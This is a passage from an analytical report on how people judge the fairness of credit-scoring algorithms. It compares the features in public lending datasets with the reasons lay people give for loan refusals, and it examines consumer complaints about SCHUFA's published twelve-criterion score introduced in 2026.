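The Behavioural Insights Team's *Fairness perceptions of algorithms and proxy information* (2020) describes a British experiment in which participants' answers affected what other people earned, whereas calling a bank unfair in an ordinary survey has no consequences for the respondent. The team ran the experiment in 2019 with the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a UK government advisory body.

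Some participants played bankers and chose between two banks. Bank A decided on loans using financial information such as salary, employment and debt, and its banker earned £5. Bank B used "advanced computing techniques" and a broader range of personal information, and its banker earned £6.50. Another 1,828 participants acted as spectators. Each saw one banker who had chosen A and one who had chosen B, and could move money between them. Moving 75 pence to Bank A's banker would make their earnings equal. The team promised to pay one in five pairs of bankers according to the spectator's decision.

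A quarter of the spectators read only this neutral description of Bank B. The others also read one of three additions, which said that Bank B's information might be linked to gender, that it might be linked to ethnicity, or that it included social media data. Each addition ended by warning that the bank might therefore offer different amounts of credit to different groups.

| Description of Bank B | Average amount moved to Bank A's banker | Spectators who moved more than 75p |
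|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 28p | 17.5% |
| Linked to gender | 62p | 31.8% |
| Linked to ethnicity | 63p | 33.5% |
| Social media data | 76p | 33.8% |

A spectator who moves more than 75 pence leaves Bank B's banker with less money than the other banker, which looks like punishment and not just a wish for equal pay. The warnings nearly doubled the share of spectators who did this. For comparison, the team asked about a bank that avoids British tax. Spectators who had read the neutral description would have taken an average of 155 pence from its banker. The team calculated that the warnings increased punishment about a third as much as tax avoidance did.

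The differences between the three warnings were not statistically significant. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation's *Public attitudes on the fair use of data and algorithms in finance* (2020) nevertheless states that people worry less about social media data than about data related to sex and ethnicity, although the averages, if anything, suggest the opposite.

The experiment does not isolate opinions about data, because each warning also mentioned unequal results. For example, spectators first read about salary as ordinary financial information used by Bank A, but the gender and ethnicity warnings then described it as something that might put a group at a disadvantage. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation suggests that salary may be a legitimate proxy, since it also helps a bank judge whether someone can repay.

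The way data is presented can also affect which information people consider fair to use. Van Berkel, Goncalves and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Information Presentation on Fairness Perceptions of Machine Learning Predictors*, showed 80 online participants possible features for a lending model and for a model that predicts reoffending. People were less willing to include a feature when they saw the data as a scatterplot than when they read a written summary. They also rejected more features for lending than for predicting crime. A figure such as 68% approval for credit reports therefore depends on how the question was asked, and a lender that describes its data differently should expect a different figure.

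### Does wider access to credit change opinions?

Unfamiliar data may show that a person with little borrowing history is reliable when a traditional model has too little information to judge her. For lenders, this is a better argument for using the data than their ability to predict default. The car buyer, for example, opened her first account only 19 months ago. If she has paid her rent on time for six years, a lender that counted rent payments might approve her.

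According to a legal blog's summary, Regulation Tomorrow's *CDEI review into bias in algorithmic decision making* (2020), the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation argued that data from non-traditional sources could improve access to credit for groups who have struggled to get it because traditional sources hold less data about them. The Centre also warned that more data and more complex models could increase indirect bias, because some of the data may stand in for characteristics such as ethnicity.

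In a 2018 Pew Research Center survey cited by the Behavioural Insights Team, 68% of American respondents found it unacceptable to calculate a personal finance score from many types of consumer data. But people rate some kinds of unconventional data much higher than others. In Kiviat's survey, rent payments scored higher than the credit report, and utility payments scored almost as high. Social media use and college major scored about two points out of five. Lenders need the argument about access mainly for social media, browsing and shopping data, because most people can already see why rent and utility payments matter.

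None of these studies tested whether the argument works. Kiviat's scenarios did not mention who would gain or lose access to loans, and she suggests this as a question for future research. The British spectators read that Bank B might treat groups differently, but they were not told that it might lend to people whom Bank A would refuse.

The closest evidence is about accuracy. British spectators who believed that Bank B made more accurate predictions took less money from its banker. At the end of the study, the researchers asked everyone to assume that Bank B was more accurate and decide again, with no effect on anyone's pay. Among those who had read the neutral description, the average amount moved to Bank A's banker fell from 28 pence to slightly below zero.

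However, the effect depended on which description spectators had read. Those who had not previously considered Bank B more accurate became more lenient if they had read the neutral description or the one about social media, but hardly changed their decision if they had read that the data might be linked to gender or ethnicity. A benefit may thus overcome people's doubts about strange data more easily than their objection to unequal treatment. Still, accuracy mainly benefits the bank, and people might respond differently to a benefit for applicants.

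Researchers could test this directly by repeating Kiviat's lending questions and telling a randomly chosen half of the respondents how many people without credit records would get a loan if the lender used each item. They should also say how many would lose one, since late rent payments would count against people who now have no credit record.

### Differences between groups and countries

Differences between groups of people seem small compared with differences between kinds of information. In the British experiment, age, gender, income, ethnicity, education and region had no significant effect on how much money spectators moved. Among spectators who had read the warning about gender, women punished Bank B somewhat more than men did, but this could have been chance. The experiment was too small to settle such questions; for ethnicity, it could have reliably detected only a difference of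 more than £1. Albach examined 56 fairness judgements across the six kinds of decision and found that a demographic characteristic had a significant effect in only five.

van Berkel and colleagues did find that women and people with more education rated features as less fair, though with only 80 participants. Politics may also play a role. According to *Dimensions of Diversity in Human Perceptions of Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), very liberal respondents consider the use of features in bail decisions less fair than very conservative ones do. Whether the same is true of loans is unclear.

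Comparisons between countries are even harder, because the American, British and Dutch researchers asked different questions. The questions match most closely on car insurance, where average ratings in both the United States and the Netherlands were slightly above the midpoint for data on how a person drives, and below it for postal codes and gender. Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues also asked Dutch respondents about burglary insurance that costs more in neighbourhoods with more burglaries, and told them that poorer people would pay more on average as a result. Respondents considered this unfair, even though the insurer was charging for the risk of burglary and did not intend to charge the poor more.

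## Comparing people's reasons with the variables in public credit datasets

People readily name credit, jobs, income and debt when they explain why a loan was refused, and most think it fair for a lender to consider an applicant's credit report or income. Chander and Srinivasan claimed that existing datasets seldom contain such features, but they did not say which ones they meant. Anyone can check the claim, because the datasets researchers use most are public and come with data dictionaries that explain each feature.

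Chander and Srinivasan quote "trades with high utilization ratio" as a phrase that is unhelpful to applicants. It is nearly identical to an entry in the dictionary for FICO's HELOC dataset, as reprinted in *Towards Explainable Deep Learning for Credit Lending* (Modarres, Louie and colleagues, 2018). If Chander and Srinivasan were thinking mainly of HELOC, they generalised from a dataset with an unusually large gap.

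### Five public datasets

Bücker and colleagues built their scorecard from the HELOC (home equity line of credit) dataset, which has 10,459 applications and 23 credit bureau features. According to Feurer (2023), in *FICO-HELOC-cleaned*, FICO released the dataset in 2018 for a competition with Google and several universities, meant to encourage research on explaining algorithms. The applicants requested credit lines of $5,000 to $150,000, according to Hugging Face's *HELOC* page.

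Papers describe the outcome variable in the HELOC dataset differently. *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (2021) quotes FICO's own description, which is whether the borrower fell at least 90 days behind on payments within 24 months of opening the account. *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (2024) describes applicants who have been more than 90 days overdue in the last two years, which sounds like a fact about their past. FICO's version is more plausible because a lender needs to predict what happens after it grants the loan.

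German Credit, the dataset that Luo and colleagues used, is much older. Its loans date from 1973 to 1975, according to the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *South German Credit* (2019), a corrected version of the same data. Hans Hofmann donated the 1,000 records to an online archive in 1994. The repository's *Statlog (German Credit Data)* (1994) page lists the 20 features, including savings, time in the current job, housing and whether the person has a telephone. The outcome is whether the borrower kept to the contract. The sample contains 700 good and 300 bad loans, a far higher share of bad loans than the bank had.

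*Default of Credit Card Clients* (Yeh, 2009) made public the Taiwan dataset, which covers 30,000 credit card customers in 2005. The data archive OpenML lists the first five features as credit limit, gender, education, marital status and age. The other 18 are the repayment status, the bill and the amount paid for each of six months. The outcome is whether the customer defaults the next month. These people already had cards, so a model built on this data would help a bank monitor its customers, not decide on applications.

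The Give Me Some Credit dataset comes from a 2011 competition on Kaggle, a website for data science contests. Empulse's *2011 Kaggle competition Give Me Some Credit* names the credit agency Credit Fusion as the source of the data. The dataset describes 150,000 borrowers by ten features, which *credit_test* (2019) lists. The outcome is whether a borrower falls at least 90 days behind on payments within two years. Copies vary in size because people clean the data differently, and Empulse's copy has 112,915 rows.

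Lending Club was an American website through which individuals lent money to each other. Its full loan records have more than 100 columns, and researchers choose among them. *What's the Price of Monotonicity?* (Koklev, 2025) uses eight features and over a million loans. *Classifying Risky P2P Loans*, an analysis published online, uses 18 features and 138,196 loans. In both, the outcome is whether the borrower repaid in full. The 18-feature version is better for comparing with laypeople's reasons because it also includes length of employment and home ownership.

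### A rule for matching features to reasons

The table below compares the datasets with five lay reasons, the four most frequent in X-Net plus assets. A reason is directly present if some feature gives the fact in terms an applicant would use, such as monthly income. It is present in disguise if a feature gives the fact only in jargon or as part of a ratio, such as loan instalments as a percentage of income. Otherwise it is absent. A feature that only correlates with a reason does not count, so education does not count as income even though educated people earn more on average.

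The last row counts the features that match none of the five reasons. For this count, a feature matches a reason if it measures something the reason refers to, whatever the feature is called. Debt includes balances and the share of card limits in use. Credit record includes late payments, credit scores, and the number and age of accounts, but not recent inquiries or newly opened accounts.

| Lay reason | HELOC | German Credit | Taiwan | Give Me Some Credit | Lending Club (18 features) |
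|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Absent | In disguise | Absent | Direct | Direct |
| Job | Absent | Direct | Absent | Absent | Direct |
| Debt | In disguise | Direct | Direct | In disguise | In disguise |
| Assets | Absent | Direct | Absent | Absent | Direct |
| Credit record | In disguise | Direct | Direct | Direct | Direct |
| Features that match no reason | 6 of 23 | 10 of 20 | 5 of 23 | 2 of 10 | 7 of 18 |

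Of HELOC's six unmatched features, three concern inquiries, two concern newly opened accounts, and one is the percentage of accounts that are instalment loans. In German Credit, the unmatched features are the loan's amount, duration and purpose, any guarantor, and the borrower's age, sex and marital status, dependants, length of residence, telephone and status as a foreign worker. In the Taiwan dataset, they are the credit limit and four personal characteristics. The only unmatched features in Give Me Some Credit are age and number of dependants. Lending Club's seven unmatched features include the loan amount, its purpose and the borrower's state.

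Altogether, 64 of the 94 features match a lay reason. This count is rough because another person could reasonably classify some features differently. Refused card applicants in the survey reported by WTOP mentioned too many recent applications, and counting that as a sixth reason would reduce HELOC's unmatched features from six to three. The Taiwan data also inflate the total by including each of three measurements six times.

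Under a stricter rule that counted a feature only if its description used an applicant's own words, HELOC would have no matches.

A direct measure can also be incomplete. The Taiwan data cover what customers owe on one card but not their other debts. German Credit records whether borrowers have other instalment plans and how many loans they have had at the bank, but not how much they owe.

### Where there is a gap

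Eight of the table's 25 cells for lay reasons are marked absent, and all eight concern income, jobs or assets. Every dataset has information on debt and on the borrower's credit record, which was the most common kind of reason in X-Net.

The claim is largely right about the HELOC and Taiwan datasets, which have no variables for an applicant's income, job or savings. It is partly right about Give Me Some Credit, which includes monthly income and a debt ratio but nothing about jobs or savings. Lending Club has at least one variable for every reason, although home ownership is the only asset it includes.

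Some descriptions of German Credit are wrong. *OpenXAI* (Agarwal, Ley and colleagues, 2022), which presents a collection of tools for testing explanation methods, lists income among the dataset's features, but the data dictionary contains no such feature. The closest one is the loan's instalments as a percentage of disposable income. Nobody can recover the borrowers' incomes from this file, because it gives the percentage only in broad classes and the published loan amounts are the result of an unknown transformation of the real ones. With the exact percentage and the real loan amount, one could estimate a borrower's disposable income. For example, a loan of 2,400 marks over 24 months costs about 100 marks a month before interest, so if the instalments took up 10% of the borrower's disposable income, that income was about 1,000 marks a month.

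Agarwal and colleagues also describe HELOC's features as partly "demographic", though none of the 23 records age, sex or family. Many researchers probably rely on summaries like these, so anyone checking whether a dataset contains a reason laypeople give should read the original data dictionary.

Less famous datasets provide further counterexamples, so "seldom" is too strong. The *Dictionary for Data set Public.xls* describes a teaching dataset with the applicant's income and employment status, the spouse's income, the value of the home and the mortgage balance. *An Experimental Study on Fairness-aware Machine Learning for Credit Scoring Problems* (Giang Thi Thu, Doan and colleagues, 2024) uses competition data on 50,000 people that include personal monthly income.

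The claim is even weaker if it is about features that people accept, not just those they mention. Kiviat's respondents rated a lender's use of credit reports slightly fairer than its use of income. HELOC lacks income, but all its information comes from credit reports, so a person could find the dataset hard to understand and still consider most of it fair to use.

### Four kinds of mismatch

The simplest mismatch is a reason that the dataset has no variable for. HELOC doesn't include income, so "your income is too low" cannot be the true reason for a low score from a model built on it. The lender can fix this only by collecting the information and putting it into the model. Kurzelewski and Radzikowski, in *Heloc credits*, suspect that doing so would also improve predictions. They attribute their own model's disappointing accuracy to the many relevant facts about a customer's finances that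 HELOC leaves out. This is plausible, but it can't be tested with HELOC alone.

In other cases, the dataset includes the concept under a technical name. *Auditing and Debugging Deep Learning Models via Decision Boundaries* (2020) lists the values for one HELOC applicant. He has never been late on 83% of his credit accounts ("PercentTradesNeverDelq"), has been at least 60 days late on three ("NumTrades60Ever2DerogPubRec"), and owes money on eight credit cards or similar accounts ("NumRevolvingTradesWBalance"). Most people would understand these facts, and many would expect them to matter.

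But translation can also change a variable's meaning. HELOC's "NetFractionRevolvingBurden" is the share of a person's card limits in use. In *Consumer-Driven Explanations for Machine Learning Decisions*, Hind, Wei and Zhang call a value above 60% "high debt" and a value of up to 40% "low debt". These labels are easy to understand but would mislead some borrowers. Someone who owes $900 on a card with a $1,000 limit would have "high debt", while someone who owes $20,000 on cards with a combined limit of $100,000 would have "low debt".

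HELOC's "ExternalRiskEstimate" is harder to translate into a reason because it is a kind of credit score that combines other information. Giving it as a reason would be as circular as giving "low credit" in X-Net. Kurzelewski and Radzikowski found that it was about nine times as important to their model as the next feature. They could predict it from the other features with an average error of 5.5%, and they left it out of their final model because applicants could not tell from it what to change.

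A feature may also have a clear name but a counterintuitive effect. Modarres and colleagues gave a neural network trained on HELOC an imaginary applicant with no credit accounts, no late payments and no recent inquiries. The network rated the applicant's risk at 1.00 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.59 for the average applicant, although many people would consider someone who has never owed anything a safe borrower. The exact number is unreliable because the training data probably included few people like this, if any. The average applicant in the data had 16 years of credit history and 20 accounts. But lenders do count a short history against people, as in the example of the invented car buyer.

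Some surprising effects are accidents of the data. Developers can prevent these by requiring predicted risk to only rise or only fall as a feature increases, as FICO did for HELOC. Koklev tested this requirement on other datasets, including German Credit, Taiwan, Give Me Some Credit and Lending Club. He measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random payer. The requirement lowered AUC by an average of 0.1% to 1.1% on these four datasets, so lenders have little reason to tolerate accidental effects. It does not prevent surprising effects that lenders intend. For example, a model in which risk always falls as a credit history gets longer will still penalise a careful person who has just opened her first account.

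Lastly, people may understand a feature but think it improper. "Foreign worker" and "gender" are easy to understand, but few applicants would accept either as a reason for a refusal. Kiviat's respondents rated gender near the bottom of her list. German Credit and Taiwan both include such features. A lender can remove them, though other features may still reveal some of the same information.

Of the two best-known datasets, HELOC has obscure feature names but nothing about sex, nationality or family. German Credit has some of the plainest feature names but also the most features that people consider improper. A researcher would therefore prefer German Credit if they measured only how easily people understand the features, and might well prefer HELOC if they measured only whether people find them legitimate.

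### Codes that look like measurements

A reason can be false even when the feature's name is translated correctly, if the feature's value is a special code rather than a measurement. HELOC uses −9, −8 and −7 as such codes. In 588 of its 10,459 rows, every feature has the value −9, which means that there is no usable record of the person. Feurer removed these rows, leaving 9,871. Dhurandhar, Iyengar and colleagues (2018) explain in *TIP* that −8 means the person has no usable accounts or inquiries, and −7 means a condition was not met.

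One example is the number of months since a person's last late payment. A value of 3 means three months ago, while −7 means that the person has never paid late. If a developer forgets this, the model will treat −7 as an ordinary number, and someone who has never paid late will appear to have done so more recently than anyone else. The lender might then tell that person that their last late payment was too recent.

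Replacing −7 with a large number everywhere would not work either, because the code means nearly the opposite for the number of months since the last inquiry. This feature excludes inquiries from the past week, and −7 apparently marks people whose latest inquiry was that recent, while −8 appears to mark people with no inquiry in the past two years. Hind, Wei and Zhang therefore had to process the special values before they could learn sensible rules from the data. Feurer turned all three codes into missing values, which is convenient but erases the difference between a person who has never been late and one with no information.

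Lenders face the same problem outside research. Experian's *Attributes Detailed Documentation*, which describes features that the bureau supplies to lenders, lists −999 as the default value for a person's age and for the age of her credit file.

German Credit's problem was more serious, because its dictionary was wrong. According to the page for the corrected version, the version researchers had been using since 1994 had "severe errors in the coding information". For example, the highest code for the property feature stands for the most valuable property in the corrected version, but the old dictionary lists real estate first and "unknown / no property" last. If both number the same categories from one to four, as seems to be the case, the old dictionary has them backwards. A researcher who relied on it would then describe homeowners as people without property, and a lender who relied on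 it could refuse a homeowner for having no property.

The feature for sex and marital status cannot be repaired. The old dictionary has separate codes for men and women, but according to the corrected one, single men share a code with women who are or have been married, so the data don't show which people with that code are women. Any result about how models built on this data treat women is doubtful. Giang Thi Thu and colleagues still listed sex as one of German Credit's protected characteristics in 2024, five years after the correction. Opinions about whether a bank should use gender, such as those Luo and colleagues collected, do not depend on how the dataset codes sex.

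Two more features, dependants and foreign workers, had their codes reversed in the file from which the corrected version was made. *Mitigating Credit Risk in Banking* reproduces the program that built the corrected version. The program subtracts each of these codes from 3, which swaps the 1s and 2s. Without that step, foreign workers would have been recorded as not foreign, and everyone else as foreign workers.

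### Why public data differ from lenders' data

Each dataset reflects the purpose of whoever released it. FICO makes scores from credit reports, so it released data from credit reports. The Taiwan data describe existing customers, so they contain bills and payments rather than answers from an application form. Lending Club had to persuade individuals to lend to strangers, which may explain why its records include income and jobs. Privacy also affects what is published. FICO anonymised its data, and the loan amounts in German Credit are not the real ones.

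The outcome recorded in all five datasets is whether people repaid, which a lender can observe only for people to whom it gave credit. In *Fairness in Credit Scoring*, Kozodoi, Jacob and Lessmann (2021) describe the resulting selection bias, in which lenders build their models from applicants they accepted in the past and so may misjudge groups they usually turned away. This is a problem for research on reasons, because the data contain hardly any of the people who would receive a refusal letter. An exception outside these five is a dataset of 690 credit card applications, described by Giang Thi Thu and colleagues, in which the outcome is whether the lender approved the application. None of the five datasets records what reason a lender gave.

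A lender can use the application form and far more bureau data than HELOC contains. For a report to Congress, the Federal Reserve examined 312 characteristics of people's credit records, compared with HELOC's 23. The Federal Reserve sorted such characteristics into the same five groups that FICO uses for its scores, so even this much bureau data would not include an applicant's income.

The dataset from Home Credit, a consumer lender, may be the public dataset that most resembles a lender's own records. A course page from 01Founders describes one table with a row for each loan application, a second that lists the applicant's earlier loans from other lenders as reported to a credit bureau, and a third that gives the monthly balances of those loans. The application table alone has 122 columns, including income, education, and whether the applicant owns a car or a home. The Home Credit dataset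 is much closer than HELOC to what the car lender knew about its applicant, though Home Credit also chose what to publish.

None of this shows which features lenders put into their models. A lender may ask for income and leave it out of the model, as the car lender did, so public datasets cannot show whether lenders' models lack the features people name. To find out, a researcher would have to ask lenders for a list of the features they use, which lenders could provide without disclosing any customer's data.

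### What researchers can use in 2026

Credit-scoring studies have relied on few datasets. In *PaMIR*, Liashkov, Varshavskiy and colleagues (2026) cite a review that found papers from 2016 to 2020 used 2.75 datasets on average, and they note that small tables such as German Credit dominate the field. The two best-known comparisons of scoring methods used eight datasets each, but only two were public in one comparison and four in the other. A 2019 claim about "existing datasets" therefore probably rested on a handful of examples.

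PaMIR is a collection of 19 public datasets with 1,237,550 loans, companies and card accounts, of which 281,766 defaulted. The datasets come from at least nine countries and have between 10 and 94 features each. The team behind PaMIR works for zypl.ai, a company that develops tools for generating artificial credit data, but this matters little for which features the datasets contain.

PaMIR's 19 datasets are less varied than they appear. Five concern businesses, which have no jobs or salaries, so only 14 can be compared with the reasons people give. Of those, one is artificial and three derive from Lending Club. PaMIR also includes Give Me Some Credit, the Taiwan data and the corrected German data. It omits HELOC and Home Credit because their licences or competition rules forbid this kind of use. Researchers who switch to PaMIR will lose the dataset with the clearest gap between its variables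 and people's reasons, and the one most like a lender's own records.

PaMIR's check on timing may be its most useful contribution to research on reasons. Many public datasets contain facts that the lender could learn only after making the loan. The Lending Club version in the table above has one, the amount recovered from borrowers after they defaulted. In data from Bondora, a European lending website, Liashkov and colleagues found 31 such columns. Thirty of them together predicted default perfectly, with an AUC of 1.00, whereas the 46 features known at the time of application reached only 0.77. A model that uses such columns will seem excellent but produce reasons that no lender could have given when deciding on the loan, such as that the applicant later failed to repay.

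Some of these problems are hard to spot. In a dataset of loans to small American businesses, 3.6% of the loans whose recorded length was a multiple of 12 months ended in default, compared with 87.7% of the others. Loans that ran their full course had lengths in whole years, so the recorded length revealed the outcome, and Liashkov and colleagues removed the feature. If a model had used it, an explanation that gave loan length as the main reason would be faithful to the model but useless to a borrower.

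Their report gives the number of features in each dataset but does not sort them by meaning. Since PaMIR stores the feature names, two people could independently apply the matching rule to the 14 consumer datasets and report how often they agree. They should count the three Lending Club tables as one source and leave out the artificial dataset, which would leave 11 sources. This would test the claim that such features are rare much better than any five datasets can.

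## Watching people react to a published score: SCHUFA in 2026

Lenders and credit bureaus usually keep the weights in their models secret, so applicants cannot judge the real features one by one. Germans have been able to do so since 17 March 2026, when SCHUFA introduced a score whose features and points it publishes. The new score uses twelve features, which SCHUFA calls criteria. Huertas, in *The 2026 SCHUFA score reforms and implications for financial services firms*, counts about 250 data items behind the scores it replaces.

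The new SCHUFA score is a scorecard, like the one Bücker and colleagues built from FICO's data, and its totals range from 100 to 999. SCHUFA promises that people can work out their score from their own data "without any statistical expertise".

Until March, consumers could see only a "basic score", which SCHUFA calculated from its scores for banks and other industries. SCHUFA never gave this score to companies, so it played no part in their decisions about consumers. Consumers now see the same score as companies that have adopted the new one.

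### Adding up one person's points

A hypothetical engineer moved to another city for a job four months ago. He has never taken out a loan or missed a payment, and he has no credit card. He has had a current account with an overdraft facility for ten years and opened a second one this year. Two online shops have checked his credit, several months apart.

| Criterion | Range | Full points for | The engineer | His points |
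|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment defaults | 100–264 | No default on record | None | 264 |
| Inquiries and new contracts for current accounts and credit cards, past 12 months | 0–117 | None | One | 82 |
| Inquiries from outside banking, past 12 months | 0–99 | None or one | Two | 71 |
| Age of current address | 0–94 | 20 years or more | 4 months | 0 |
| Age of oldest credit card | 0–81 | 15 years or more | No card | 24 |
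| Age of oldest bank contract | 0–69 | 20 years or more | 10 years | 49 |
| Instalment loans taken out, past 12 months | 0–66 | None | None | 66 |
| Longest remaining term of any instalment loan | 0–61 | No loan, or at most three years left | No loan | 61 |
| Property loan or guarantee for one | 0–55 | Has one | None | 0 |
| Identity check | 0–38 | Identity checked | Checked | 38 |
| Age of newest credit line | 0–36 | No credit line, or one older than two years | None | 36 |
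| Record with instalment loans | 0–19 | Repaid one | Never had one | 9 |
| Total | 100–999 | | | 700 |

A credit line here is a loan that the customer can draw on repeatedly. Nine of the point rules come from SCHUFA's pages on the criteria. The rules for credit lines, recent instalment loans and remaining terms come from Jäger (2026), *Neuerungen bei der Schufa*, a guide from the German consumer finance site Biallo.

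Expatica, a website for people living abroad, lists SCHUFA's score classes. Scores from 776 are "outstanding", those from 709 "good" and those from 642 "acceptable", and anything lower is "sufficient". The engineer's 700 points are acceptable. If he had stayed in his home of ten years, he would have had 763 points, which is good. If he had also not had the second account, he would have had 798, which is outstanding.

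Payment defaults carry the most points, 264, but the difference they make among people who have a score is smaller, because SCHUFA calculates no score while a default is unpaid. Someone who has just settled a default gets 100 points, rising to 135 after a year and 152 after two, so a settled default lowers the score by 112 to 164 points. The ages of the address, the card and the bank contract can together make a difference of 244 points. A person who moves after 20 years in one home loses 94 points at once, nearly as many as the 112 lost for a default settled two years ago.

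Everyone who has always paid gets the same 264 points, so their scores differ only because of the other eleven criteria. This probably explains why those criteria attracted so many complaints.

### Objections to the criteria

*Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), by vzbv, the federation of Germany's consumer advice centres, analyses complaints the centres recorded from March to May. The centres write up cases they find especially notable, and the federation points out that the collection can't show how common such cases are, either among people who seek advice or in the population. The complaints show what some people object to once they can see the criteria.

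One such objection was about moving house. A consumer in Hesse asked, "What does my apartment have to do with my finances?" Others complained of losing points for switching to a cheaper provider, or argued that nobody should lose points for changing banks to avoid account fees. People do lose points for changing banks under SCHUFA's rules. SCHUFA deducts 35 points for a year for one new account and all 117 for three or more, unless they fall within 28 days of each other and so count as one. The complaint is weaker for phone contracts, because SCHUFA deducts nothing for a first inquiry from outside banking and 28 points for a second.

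Two days after the score appeared, a consumer in Baden-Württemberg objected to the criterion for the oldest credit card. He wrote that it discriminated against the young and against people who had never needed a card, and asked whether living on credit for longer made someone a better customer. He partly misunderstood the criterion, since SCHUFA counts cards with a credit limit even if the customer pays the bill in full every month. He was right that people without a card can get no more than 24 of the 81 points, but new cardholders get fewer at first, with none for six months and only 23 after a year.

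Another consumer complained that having to keep a credit card for 15 years, the age at which SCHUFA awards full points, benefited only the banks. Both people knew from the published rules which criterion they were objecting to, and the second also knew its threshold. Knowing the rules had not persuaded them that these criteria should count. While the formula was secret, they could have complained about the secrecy, but hardly about a 15-year threshold.

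A 22-year-old in Saxony said he was rated badly for circumstances that come with his age. SCHUFA does not use age itself as a criterion, according to Jäger. But a 22-year-old who opened his first account with an overdraft at 18 gets only 23 of the 69 points for his oldest bank contract, however reliably he pays. Some accounts opened earlier can count too, but SCHUFA notes that many youth accounts have no overdraft and therefore don't affect the score.

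These complaints fit both of Kiviat's tests. People deny that moving has anything to do with repayment, and they object that a careful customer looking for lower fees gets the same points as someone who urgently needs credit.

One man with more than €300,000 in liquid funds and no debts objected to his score of 695, which is only acceptable. His complaint was mainly about a missing criterion rather than one SCHUFA uses, because SCHUFA holds no information on assets. In an older representative survey, two out of three Germans wrongly believed that their occupation and wealth affected their SCHUFA score.

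Having no debts cannot fully explain the man's score. A person who has never had a loan, a credit card or an overdraft facility loses 55 points for the property loan, 57 for the card, 51 for the bank contract and 10 for the instalment loan record, or 173 in total. The man was 304 points short of the maximum, so he must have lost at least 131 for other reasons, perhaps a recent move, several inquiries or a settled default. The federation does not report his points for each criterion. An adviser could have used them to tell him within minutes where he had lost the rest.

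vzbv also concludes that several criteria can count against people without any evident increase in their risk of default. The complaints cannot establish this. Someone who has always paid may still belong to a group that defaults more often than average, and only repayment data can settle whether people who have recently moved do.

### SCHUFA's reasons for the criteria

SCHUFA publishes a reason for each of the disputed criteria.

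| Criterion | SCHUFA's reason |
|---|---|
| Current address | People who have lived somewhere only briefly are more likely to get into payment difficulties |
| Accounts and cards, past 12 months | People who apply for and open many of them default more often |
| Oldest credit card | A bank has trusted the customer with a limit, and only time shows whether the customer handles it responsibly |
| Oldest bank contract | People who have kept to their contracts for longer have shown for longer that they handle money responsibly |
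| Property loan | People with one default less often, having passed a detailed check and usually having stable finances |
| Open instalment loan | The payments leave less money for other spending |

SCHUFA's pages on the criteria make some statistical claims but give no default rates. For the address criterion, SCHUFA cites "the statistics" without stating how much riskier a new resident is, or whether the difference remains among people who are otherwise alike. It has given a figure for past defaults, calculating that people who settled one in the past three years are ten times as likely to fail to pay again as people with none. Consumers can therefore check that SCHUFA added up their score correctly, but they have to take most of its predictions on trust. Publishing the figures would let outsiders test these claims, even if many people still didn't think the information fair to use, as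 in Kiviat's survey.

The reason for counting a property loan relies partly on another lender's judgement. SCHUFA gives 55 points to someone with a current property loan and none to someone without one, so a person who bought her home outright gets none of these points, and a homeowner who pays off her mortgage apparently loses them. SCHUFA treats instalment loans the opposite way, giving no points while the loan is open and 19 once the borrower has repaid it. Each rule may be statistically sound, but a customer who has learned from the instalment loan rule that repaying a loan helps would draw the wrong conclusion about property loans.

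SCHUFA has also responded more directly to complaints from young people. It told Jäger that two-thirds of those aged 18 to 25 have a good or outstanding score, and that the new score can improve quickly. This shows that young people can score well, but it doesn't explain why a short history should count against them at all, which is what the 22-year-old wanted to know.

SCHUFA replies that it has halved the weight of inquiries, from 40% in its current score for banks to about 20%. This matches the table, where the two inquiry criteria make up 216 of the 999 points. But a lower weight does not resolve another objection from people who complained to the advice centres, that they cannot control how often companies ask about them and can lose points for an inquiry even if they pay the bill on time.

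A customer who switches banks and closes her oldest account could also lose points for the age of her oldest contract, because data protection rules may prevent SCHUFA from counting the closed account indefinitely. According to vzbv, SCHUFA says it is working on solutions.

For now, SCHUFA advises people to choose financial products they can keep for a long time, and to take out one large loan instead of several small ones. Some consumers told the advice centres they felt forced to choose providers and contracts with the score in mind. The federation vzbv had foreseen this in *Verbrauchergerechtes Bonitäts-Scoring* (2025). If people know that moving house often lowers their score, they have a reason to avoid it, although staying put does not make them pay their bills any sooner. A secret criterion would not have this effect, nor would one based only on whether people pay.

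### Complaints about the changeover and the replies

Other complaints would probably have arisen whatever criteria SCHUFA had chosen. People saw their rating fall although their finances and payment habits had not changed. One person moved up under the old system, then "crashed" a day later under the new one.

SCHUFA says the two scores are not comparable because it changed the weight of some criteria and added others. Huertas reports that SCHUFA expected 83% of consumers to stay in the same class, 9% to rise and 8% to fall, with most of the falls being from outstanding to good. If these shares held for all 68 million people in SCHUFA's files, more than five million would have dropped a class. Even more would have risen, but those people had little reason to visit an advice centre.

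The published points show why the engineer has 700 points today, but to find out why he was in a better class in February, he would also need the old formula. His class may have fallen simply because SCHUFA changed its method. A consumer in Saxony complained the day after the launch that people could see neither which factors had caused a change nor how to improve their score. Under the new rules, it is much easier to see how to improve a score than why it changed.

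Several people were also unhappy with how SCHUFA dealt with them. Some received general explanations when they had asked about their own case. One wrote in early April to request information and a correction, and had heard nothing by early May. Another wanted SCHUFA to correct its record of how long he had lived at his address. SCHUFA told him to supply an official certificate of residence at his own expense, and he did not learn where the wrong information had come from. The published rules do at least show that such an error can lower a score by up to 94 points.

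SCHUFA could solve these problems without changing its criteria, by answering letters properly and correcting dates free of charge. Better service would not help the consumer who thinks his apartment is irrelevant to his score. A count of complaints about "transparency" that combined service problems with objections to the criteria would therefore be a poor guide to what needs fixing.

It is also unclear which score a company used. In the spring, SCHUFA reported that about 25% of the companies that had used its industry scores were using the new score, and it expected about half of its customers to do so by the end of 2026. Banks generally have to notify their supervisor and get approval before they switch, and the transition runs until the end of 2028. In Jäger's guide, Christine Steffen of the consumer advice centre in North Rhine-Westphalia criticised the transition because consumers can't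 tell which score applies to them in the meantime or how it came about. Someone whose bank has refused her a loan may find a plausible reason, such as a recent move, among the new score's twelve criteria, even though the bank didn't use that score.

### The 2023 ruling and section 37a

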